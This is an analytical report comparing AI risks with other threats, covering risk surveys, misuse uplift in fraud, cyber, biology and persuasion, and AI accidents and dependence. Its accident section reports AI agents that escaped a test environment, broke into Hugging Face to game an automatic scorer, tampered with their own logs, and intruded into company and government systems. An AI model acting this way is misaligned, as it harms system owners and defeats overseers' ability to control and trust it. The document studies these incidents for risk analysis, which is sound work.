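A year earlier, AI had been 10th in the Allianz survey with 10%, but it was then listed as an example under "New technologies", where some people who worried about AI may not have looked for it. That category ranked 11th, 12th, 14th, 12th and 10th from 2021 to 2025, according to Allianz Commercial, so the only big jump came in the year it was renamed. The new name probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because AI also entered the Forum's top ten for the current year, and the Forum kept its risk definitions broadly the same. But the published figures don't show how much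 of the jump reflects greater concern.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, does not list AI as a separate threat. In *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026*, Stares (2025) asked experts about 30 possible conflicts and crises in the coming year. He left out broad trends, including technological developments, because their effects are too difficult to judge over a short period. AI appears only in the description of one event, a "highly disruptive" AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure in the United States.

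Respondents rated the AI-enabled cyberattack as high in impact and moderately likely, which the survey defines as an even chance. That places it in the top tier of ten contingencies, alongside a crisis over Taiwan and clashes between Russia and NATO countries. The ranking does not show that AI raised the level of concern, because the Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey* archive, in its summary of the 2019 edition, already describes cyberattacks on the US as a consistent top-tier concern, years before ChatGPT. To measure the effect of AI, the organisers could give half of the respondents the same item without the words "artificial intelligence–enabled" and compare the scores.

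### Who answers

The World Economic Forum also surveys business executives about risks to their own countries. The survey it ran between March and June 2025 covered 34 risks and 116 economies. AI was among the top five risks in 20 countries and ranked first in three of them, while geoeconomic confrontation was among the top five in 16. The Forum's panel of global experts, considering the same two-year period, ranked geoeconomic confrontation 1st and AI 30th. Executives evidently rank risks to their own economies differently from how experts rank risks to the world, although the surveys also differ in their lists of risks and scoring.

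Allianz's respondents are its business customers, brokers, underwriters and other risk specialists, so they think mainly about losses to companies. They rank human health risks, such as a pandemic, 19th out of 20, while the British register, which covers harm to a whole country, has a pandemic among its most severe risks. Many of the AI problems they have in mind, such as failed projects and biased decisions about customers, would not belong in a ranking of security risks. Their concern about AI is also compatible with enthusiasm for it. Of the 1,084 who compared its benefits and risks for their industry, 44% saw more benefits and 19% saw more risks.

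Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% were current or former US government employees. The researchers asked them to rank threats from AI only against one another, as a Delphi study of 272 experts also did. Their answers therefore show which uses and failures of AI worry them most, but not how they rank AI against other threats such as war or disease.

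Misuse by adversaries ranked first, with 72% of respondents placing it in their top three. Automated disinformation followed with 51%. Security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI each had 39%. Misuse may have scored higher because that option covered both biological and cyber weapons. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release on the results, reports that 87% agreed that AI can work out sensitive information from public or commercial data, but only 6% put this narrower threat in their top three. All respondents saw the options in the same order, which may also have favoured some of them.

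The practitioners' median estimate was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The press release reports this as 33% of respondents expecting AI to do so, which is a different claim. The median implies that at least half of the respondents thought this outcome less likely than not.

Forty percent of respondents estimated at least a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk and the level they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above that level. This result compares AI risk with what respondents would accept and doesn't rank it against other threats.

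The participants in these two surveys also cannot represent the whole profession. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may include too many people who already consider AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work. The Council on Foreign Relations sent its survey to about 15,000 people and received about 620 replies, a response rate of 4%.

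| Survey | Who answered | Period | How the list treats AI | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, first choice | Over 1,300 experts | 2026 | One of 33 global risks; cyber and misinformation separate | 8th |
| World Economic Forum, severity | The same experts | Two years | The same list | 30th |
| World Economic Forum, severity | The same experts | Ten years | The same list | 5th |
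| World Economic Forum, executives | Business leaders in 116 economies | Two years | One of 34 national risks | Top five in 20 countries |
| Allianz Commercial | 3,338 business and insurance respondents | 2026 | One of 20 business risks; includes misinformation | 2nd |
| Stares | About 620 foreign policy experts | 2026 | Only as part of a cyberattack | Top tier of three |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 security practitioners | Mostly unspecified | Threats from AI only | None |

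### Concern and danger

Surveys like these are good for finding out what a group worries about. They can also track how those worries change if the organisers keep the question and the list of risks the same, but organisers often change them. The World Economic Forum, for example, changed its first-choice question for the 2025 edition. Respondents had previously chosen up to five risks from a separate list of 20, so earlier percentages can't be compared with the 4% for AI.

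Even a real change in concern may not reflect a change in danger. The share of the Forum's respondents who named extreme weather as their first choice fell from 14% to 8% in a single year as trade conflict became more prominent, although the climate had not become safer. In the Allianz survey, natural catastrophes fell from 3rd to 5th place, which Allianz Commercial attributes partly to a quiet hurricane season in 2025. Insured losses from them still reached $100 billion for the sixth year running.

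AI could rise in the rankings just as quickly. In July and August 2026, after the practitioners' survey had closed, the public learned of several cases in which AI models broke out of their limits and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, is sure that these cases would have influenced its results. The other surveys are older, so all the surveys may understate current concern about AI.

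A share of votes is also not a probability. If every respondent believed that a global AI crisis had a 30% chance of happening this year and a major war had a 40% chance, none would choose AI first. Rare disasters rank especially low when respondents choose the most likely crisis. Infectious diseases received about 1% of the Forum's first choices, which is reasonable if a severe pandemic has a small chance of starting in a given year, however many people it might kill. An unlikely but catastrophic loss of control over AI would rank low for the same reason.

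Severity ratings, by contrast, take account of how bad a risk could be, but the Forum does not convert them into deaths or financial losses. Readers therefore cannot tell from AI's 5th place whether respondents expect it to do nearly as much damage as extreme weather or a tenth as much.

The survey by Stares is closest to the British method because respondents judged likelihood and impact separately, but its results are hard to reconcile with the British register. The American experts gave a highly disruptive cyberattack an even chance within one year, while British officials gave their cyber attack scenarios a 5–25% chance over two years and only a moderate impact. The United States may be a more attractive target, or the experts may have had a much milder event in mind than "highly disruptive" suggests. There is no way to know, because the survey did not specify a number of casualties or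 a cost.

Insurance claims provide a partial check on businesses' concern about AI. According to Allianz's *AI Risk*, confirmed losses from AI remain limited, and AI would not rank among the main causes of loss in current claims data. The company thinks that losses lag behind adoption and that the data miss many cases, because investigators often can't prove that a criminal used AI to write a phishing email. Both explanations are plausible, though an insurer has a commercial interest in customers taking new risks seriously. AI's 2nd place in the Allianz survey reflects businesses' expectations more than their losses so far.

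## How does AI misuse compare with the same threats without AI?

Recorded losses, such as those in Allianz's claims data, are a useful check on fears about AI, but they are not enough to assess misuse risk. Some of the harm people now do with AI would have happened anyway, so the comparison requires an estimate of uplift (how much AI adds to the threat) as well as a baseline.

The evidence on what AI adds varies a lot in quality. An incident shows that someone used AI in a real attack or crime, but seldom whether they would have failed without it. A controlled trial measures that difference directly, though under artificial conditions. A capability test shows what a model can do, such as find a flaw in software, but not who would use it or against whom. A forecast is a judgement about future events.

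### Cyber attack

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks between September 2025 and August 2026. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026), 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were "nationally significant". The agency estimates that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations nearly $20 billion a year, according to UA.News' *UK Cyber Centre Warns of AI Attacks by 2028*. One attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 caused more than $260 million in direct losses.

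The agency's annual counts of nationally significant incidents are hard to use as evidence of AI's effect. The count rose from 89 to 204 in the previous year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). The reported count then fell by 61%, to 80, just as better AI models became available to attackers. But The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in April 2026 that it was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week. At that rate, there would have been about 120 by the start of April, well above the 80 later given for the whole year. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents. Without an explanation, the fall is not good evidence that serious attacks became rarer.

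The information about how attackers use AI is better. The agency found that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a summary by a technology trade body. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with familiar methods, namely phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. Attackers have adopted AI, however. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* describes Russian groups that adapt and retrain open-source models for their own intelligence needs.

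The absence of a new class of attack is only partly reassuring, because AI can still increase the number of attacks. A hypothetical gang that takes a week to search each company for a known weakness, and breaks into one company in 20, would search 50 companies in 50 weeks and break into two or three. If AI cut each search to one working day, the gang could search 250 companies in the same time and break into 12 or 13 with the same technique. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts roughly this pattern, with AI unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

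AI may also change who can attack. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers to British business leaders, says that the most serious attacks used to rely on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and warns that new AI models are becoming capable of work that once required rare expertise. This warning is about what the models can do, and it matters most for criminals with little skill. Hostile states, which are behind much of the current danger, already employ experts. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. For these attackers, AI is more likely to increase the number of operations than to make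 a first serious attack possible.

AI companies test whether their models can find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, but it is difficult to estimate expected harm from the results. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out that few published risk models explain how such capabilities would cause damage. It estimates that self-spreading malware built with AI could add billions of dollars a year in damage, but this estimate depends on a small pilot survey.

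The agency considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 AI-powered malware will feature in ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure such as power stations, airports and hospitals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The forecast could come true without any rise in total harm if gangs that already attack hospitals switch to AI tools. Horne's separate warning of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" is a claim about uplift, because it concerns the total number of incidents.

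Defenders use AI too, so a comparison should measure the uplift that remains after they respond. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that a British government project using AI to search official code for vulnerabilities found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from such tools, while those with old systems and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. AI could therefore make a large bank safer while leaving a small supplier less safe.

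### Fraud

Fraud has the most detailed figures, mainly because victims report their losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) attributes $17.7 billion (85%) of this to cyber-enabled fraud. Using the FBI's total as the baseline for cyber attacks and then adding fraud would therefore count most of the losses twice.

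The FBI's report on 2025 was the first to count complaints that mention AI separately. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports 22,364 such complaints and more than $893 million in losses. Those losses are about 5% of the total from cyber-enabled fraud, and the complaints are about 5% of the roughly 453,000 fraud complaints in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average loss is therefore nearly the same, at about $40,000 per complaint that mentions AI and $39,000 per fraud complaint overall.

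The victims look similar as well. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, older adults lost $352 million to AI-related scams, or 39% of the AI total. Americans over 60 accounted for 37% of all losses reported to the FBI. However, AI-related losses are more concentrated in investment scams, which account for $632 million of the $893 million, or 71%, but only about half of losses from cyber-enabled fraud as a whole. Even so, AI-related cases make up just 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams.

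SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million in losses involving AI "a floor, not a ceiling", and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI itself accepts the figure may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages that deceived them. But the figure could still exceed the losses that AI added, because some of these victims would have lost their money to a scammer who didn't use AI, and some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer offered a fake investment in it.

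Losses from fraud that used AI can be much larger than the losses AI added. Suppose scammers actually used AI in 30% of cyber-enabled fraud, or $5.3 billion of losses. If a quarter of those losses would not have happened without AI, it added about $1.3 billion, which is more than the FBI's figure. If the share was a tenth, AI added about $530 million, which is less than the FBI's figure.

Total losses reported to the FBI rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if there had been no AI-related losses in 2024, the $893 million in AI-related losses reported for 2025 would explain only about a fifth of that increase. The rest came from complaints that did not mention AI. Either something other than AI is driving most of the growth or victims often can't tell that AI was used, and the complaints aren't enough to determine which.

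### Biological and chemical attack

Biological and chemical attacks have been rare, and the best-known ones killed few people compared with ordinary crime. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five. The main concern is an attack far worse than any of these, such as the catastrophic scenario in the British register. The baseline risk without AI is therefore mostly the small probability of such an attack, which nobody can estimate by counting past attacks.

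A controlled trial provides the best evidence of what AI adds. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from the summer of 2025, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants tried to learn five tasks without technical instruction. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

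Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

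Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They greatly underestimated how hard the work would be. But their predictions imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which lies inside the confidence interval, so the trial can't rule out the uplift they expected.

Other results from the trial slightly favour AI. About 69% of the AI group learned to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. Participants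 in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. Companies have since released stronger models, and people are getting better at using them. But the trial was easier than reality in other respects, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. The trial did not cover chemical weapons. Several developers added extra safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, so those safeguards are not evidence of a measured uplift.

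For such a severe threat, even a modest uplift could matter without ever appearing in records of past harm. If an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and AI makes it 1.4 times as likely, expected deaths rise from 100 to 140 a year. (This is only an illustration, because a 1.4-fold improvement in laboratory work would not translate directly into a 1.4-fold increase in attacks.) The chance that ten years pass without an attack falls only from 99.0% to 98.6%, so a decade without one would give officials almost no evidence about whether AI had increased the danger.

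### Political influence

Influence operations are even harder to count. Unlike scam victims, who can report their losses, people who change their minds because of a covert campaign may never know it existed. Counting campaigns would not measure how many opinions they changed, and most political persuasion is legitimate. Researchers can, however, compare AI with human persuaders on the same task.

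Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, a person or an AI model tried to persuade a participant of a position on British policy in a text conversation. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes in the first experiment. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic, to isolate the effect of persuasion.

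| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. AI did better even though the debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance, competed for cash prizes and, through the coaching, could practise against the AI model that had beaten them.

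AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than the debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were largely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. Someone running a dishonest campaign would therefore lose little persuasiveness by letting AI invent facts.

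In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. These donations make it harder to dismiss the other results as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

However, the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

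The experiments also did not measure how hard it is to get people's attention, because the participants were paid volunteers. Suppose a covert campaign contacts a million people and 1% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If those 10,000 people shift by 12.9 points, average opinion among the million moves by 0.13 points, and about 0.02 points of that shift remain some months later. Doubling the number of people who talk to the chatbot would affect average opinion more than the choice between AI and an elite debater.

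AI's larger effect may be to lower labor costs. At 14 minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take one person about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work, whereas AI could conduct them all on the same day. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations with members of the public. These reports do not show that the operations changed anyone's mind.

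### Two readings of the evidence

One reading of this evidence is that AI mostly makes existing crimes easier to commit, and that the harm it adds is still small compared with the harm that occurs without it. About 95% of reported fraud losses have no recorded connection with AI, and cyber attackers still break in using familiar methods. The biology trial also shows that high test scores need not lead to practical success, since the models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge but did not clearly help novices finish the work.

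On the opposing reading, past harm is a poor guide when AI improves so fast. If a dangerous capability doubled every four months, it would grow 16-fold between the biology trial in mid-2025 and the end of October 2026. The FBI's figures cover the same period as the trial, so they may be weak evidence of what criminals can do with newer models. Harm might also arrive suddenly if models improve for years without being quite good enough for a task and then become good enough.

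These readings partly reflect different expectations about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) contrasts a "normal technology" view, in which AI spreads gradually through institutions, with an "autonomous power" view, in which it may become far more capable and escape human control. People who hold the first view have more reason to trust the historical record. But there is reason to doubt that record even if AI never becomes autonomous, because a model that only follows instructions could still be much more useful to a criminal in 2027 than in 2025.

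The first reading better describes past fraud and cyber attacks. It would gain support if AI's share of fraud losses stayed near 5% while investigators became better at detecting AI use, if a larger trial with current models again found little benefit for novices, or if hardly anyone wanted to talk to the persuasive chatbots used in covert campaigns.

The second reading would gain support if unskilled criminals began carrying out attacks that used to require experts, if total losses rose sharply from scams that need long personal conversations, or if a new biology trial found that AI triples novices' success rate. In cyber security, the clearest sign would be a sustained rise in serious incidents under an unchanged definition, especially if attackers were exploiting new vulnerabilities much sooner after their discovery.

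The absence of a catastrophic biological attack doesn't favour either reading, because both imply that almost any given year will pass without one. The case for taking that threat seriously has to rest on trials, capability tests and judgement. For fraud, by contrast, a few more years of consistent figures could settle much of the argument.

| Threat | Baseline harm | Evidence of uplift | Uncertainty of the comparison |
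|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Nearly $20 billion a year for British organisations; 337 incidents needing official support in the year to August 2026 | Incidents: attackers use AI, but for known kinds of attack. Forecast: AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on infrastructure by 2028 | High: annual counts are inconsistent, and nobody has measured how many attacks would have failed without AI |
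| Fraud | $17.7 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | Incidents: $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI | Moderate for the baseline, high for uplift: victims may miss AI, and some would have lost money anyway |
| Biological and chemical attack | Few deaths in past attacks, but a small chance of catastrophe | Controlled trial, biology only: 5.2% success with AI and 6.6% without; pooled estimate of 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 | Very high: few participants succeeded, the models date from 2025, and the baseline probability is unknown |
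| Political influence | No agreed measure | Controlled trials: AI leads human persuaders by 4 to 8 points at first and 1.5 points after five to ten months | Moderate for persuasion in paid text conversations, very high for real campaigns |

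## How do AI accidents and dependence on AI compare with other failures?

Unlike fraud, hacking and other forms of misuse, AI accidents and dependence on AI can cause harm without anyone intending it, so the useful comparisons are with human mistakes, faulty software and power cuts.

### How an agent causes harm nobody intended

An AI agent receives a goal, a set of tools and some limits, and then chooses its own steps. If the permitted steps don't reach the goal, the agent may try others, such as using a password it finds in a public file. Training can encourage this because developers often reward a model for results, and the model can learn to earn the reward in a way they never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Whether it causes harm depends on the barriers around the agent, such as an isolated test environment, staff who monitor it, and access controls on other people's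 systems.

In July 2026 these barriers failed together. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing its models on cyber security problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the case and found that 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

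OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test, according to Fortune (2026). METR and Redwood broadly agree. The agents had already found a way to generate answers, and they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get it to accept those answers. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

This still counts as an accident because no person meant the harm, but to Hugging Face it looked much like a deliberate attack. Ordinary software faults don't search for weaknesses or try another way in when the first is blocked. Past rates of software failure are therefore a poor guide to this kind of accident, for the same reason that past attacks are a poor guide to future terrorism.

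### What the 2026 incidents did

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three companies' systems during tests. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. That month, OpenAI also apologised to Australia because OpenAI agents had accessed four government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*, the agents wrote files inside the Medicare system, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed anyone's medical records.

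In October, India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, announced that AI agents from several developers had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, an official said the damage was relatively limited because the developers noticed the activity and alerted the government in time.

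The reported consequences are mostly intrusions and exposed data, with no deaths or long interruptions to essential services. The models in the Hugging Face attack lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and some had far more computing time to reason than customers can buy, so the attack is better evidence about developers' test environments than about the agent a shop might use to answer emails.

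But ordinary users have had accidents too. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, lists AI agents that wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and disrupted commercial platforms. Jackson places the damaging incidents so far at the lower end of the cost scale.

### Human error and software faults

Ordinary failures are much more expensive. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites an estimate by Splunk, a software company, that unplanned outages cost the world's 2,000 largest companies an average of $300 million each per year, or $600 billion in total. Splunk sells tools for preventing outages, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a tenth of that total would be $60 billion a year. Splunk attributes 43% of these outages to problems with networks and IT environments, 24%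 to failures of applications or infrastructure, and 30% to cyber security problems.

None of these categories separates out human error, which can contribute to all of them, as when someone writes a faulty update or leaves a password where others can find it. In one of the Indian cases, agents found passwords that a company had stored in plain text. The intrusion required both the company's mistake and the agents' behaviour. The passwords were already a hazard, and the agents made their use more likely, so counting the whole loss as an AI accident would ignore the risk that already existed.

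Jackson expects such accidents to become routine. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. Better safety devices can't prevent them all, because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. Agents add fast, unpredictable behaviour to systems that already fit Perrow's description. Jackson considers single incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars plausible. Each would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but many small ones could add up to a large loss. A thousand accidents at $5 million each would cost $5 billion, though none would be a large enough emergency to be scored in a national register.

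Perrow's theory explains why accidents should be expected but does not predict how often they will happen. To compare agents with human staff, an analyst would need each group's number of harmful errors per thousand similar tasks and the average damage per error. An agent that makes half as many harmful errors per task as a person but does ten times as many tasks would make five times as many harmful errors in total.

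### What incident databases can count

Incident databases, such as the one run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), collect reported cases of harm from AI, largely from the news. People can use them to learn what kinds of accident happen, but they are much less useful for estimating how often accidents happen, because they leave out tasks that went well and accidents nobody noticed.

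The Indian cases show how large the second gap may be. According to The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*, none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions. CERT-In learned of all of them from the developers, who reported them voluntarily. A database that relied on victims' reports would have recorded none of them. A developer that looked less carefully, or did not report what it found, would have appeared safer than one that searched its logs and disclosed the intrusions.

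Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events everyone has missed by comparing two independent lists. If victims had found half of the cases that developers found, we could reasonably guess that they had also found about half of the cases that developers missed. When victims find none of the cases that developers found, this method gives no estimate.

The number of incidents also depends on the definition of an incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, or 700 if each agent counts separately. A database of harms would also give little or no weight to near misses. *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes one from July 2025, when an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an official release of an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because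 they contained a syntax error, which seems to have prevented a much larger event.

### Three failures that spread

That release could have affected so many computers because they all received the same software. Dependence on AI creates risk in the same way, and the best evidence about the scale of that risk comes from failures that had little to do with AI.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. In October 2025 a fault in one automated system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted websites and apps around the world. On 28 April 2025 a cascading surge in voltage cut off electricity across mainland Spain and Portugal. Several people died in Spain, some from the fumes of a generator.

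| Failure | Duration | Reach | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global IT outage, July 2024 | Hours to about ten days, depending on the machine | About 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion in direct losses for large US companies (Parametrix, an insurer) |
| AWS outage, October 2025 | About 15 hours | Some 17 million user reports from more than 60 countries | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses (CyberCube, a risk modelling firm) |
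| Iberian power failure, April 2025 | About 12 to 16 hours | Most of the two countries' nearly 60 million people | €1.6 billion (Spain's main employers' association) to €4.5 billion (RBC, a bank) |

The costs are not directly comparable, because insurance covers only part of a loss. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10–20% of the $5.4 billion loss from the 2024 outage. If the same share applied to the AWS outage, its total loss would be between $190 million and $5.8 billion. That range is too wide to show whether the AWS outage cost far less than the 2024 outage or about as much.

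In a fourth case, which involved AI services directly, Microsoft's email and office services failed for more than 12 hours on 12 November 2026. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports estimated insured losses of $300 million to $500 million. CFOtrends' Czech article *Digitální závislost má svou cenu. Výpadek jediného dodavatele může ochromit celý byznys* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both had trouble connecting to Microsoft's tools. A company that had bought both chatbots to avoid depending on either would have had the same problem with both.

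CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) puts the U.S. cost of that outage and other recent ones at more than $6 billion. Its comparison with natural disasters needs some care, because a flood destroys houses, while much of the work that stops when email fails is only postponed.

The impact of a failure depends most on whether users have an alternative. During the Microsoft outage, British police forces could not receive online crime reports, so they asked people to phone about urgent matters. Trading on Euronext's exchanges continued even though some clients' emails didn't arrive. The Iberian power failure left fewer alternatives, because payments, trains and phone networks all need electricity. UK Government officials used lessons from that failure in their scenario for a national power outage, which scores one band higher for impact than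 digital resilience failure.

For now, the failure of an AI provider would probably do less damage than a long power cut, since most people could still do their jobs, if more slowly. This could change as organisations cut the staff or older systems that would take over. AI also adds to older dependencies without replacing them. ARI points out that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and that even with backup power they can't serve anyone if their fibre links fail.

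### How concentrated are the providers?

Two companies dominate the British cloud market, which shows how concentrated the infrastructure beneath AI can be. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* warns that customers may feel locked in to one provider and find it hard to switch or to use several. It also links cloud computing to AI because dominant technology companies have the money to develop AI models, and it says this concentrates AI risk in the same few firms. The analysis connects greater reliance on digital platforms with a possible technological failure in critical financial infrastructure, but gives no probability for such a failure.

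ARI describes the market for AI models in similar terms. A handful of companies build the general models that most AI tools run on, and they train them on substantially overlapping data. Errors in a shared model can be harder to notice than an outage. If 100 banks use one model to detect fraud, they will all notice at once when it goes down, but they may all miss the same crimes for months if it fails to recognise a new kind of fraud. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this situation an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns of correlated failures. Switching to a rival model may not help much if the rival learned from the same data.

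The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators, warned in 2025 that widespread adoption of AI in finance needs monitoring for national security, cyber and "other unanticipated risks". ARI wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would give the industry a lead agency and common security standards.

The evidence of concentration is strong, but the evidence of severe dependence is weaker. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week, but people can use AI often without depending on it. An official who summarises documents with a chatbot, for example, can still read them without it. Regulators would learn more from asking which services would stop within a day if a given model became unavailable, and how long it would take to restore them without it.

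### One hundred firms, one provider

An invented example shows why shared providers are a problem for rankings. Suppose 100 firms each run their own system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one system fails each year. The chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 0.3%, and the chance that 50 or more fail is practically zero (about 6 in 10⁷²).

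Now suppose that all 100 firms rely on one provider, which also has a 1% chance of failing each year. The expected number of firm failures is still one a year (0.01 × 100). But on average, no firm fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 fail together in the remaining year.

At £1 million per failure, both arrangements have an expected loss of £1 million a year. This assumes that the hundredth failure costs no more than the first. In practice, a failed firm's customers can go to a competitor only if some of the 100 firms are still working.

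Suppose the first ten failures in a year cost £1 million each and every further one costs £5 million. If all 100 firms fail in a year, the loss is £460 million (10 × £1 million + 90 × £5 million). The expected loss stays at about £1 million if the firms use independent systems, because more than ten failures almost never happen, but it rises to £4.6 million if they share one provider.

| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance in a year that 50 or more firms fail | Expected loss a year |
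|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems, 1% each | 1 | Practically 0 | £1 million |
| One provider, 1% | 1 | 1% | £4.6 million |
| Two providers with 50 firms each, 1% each | 1 | About 2% | £4.2 million |
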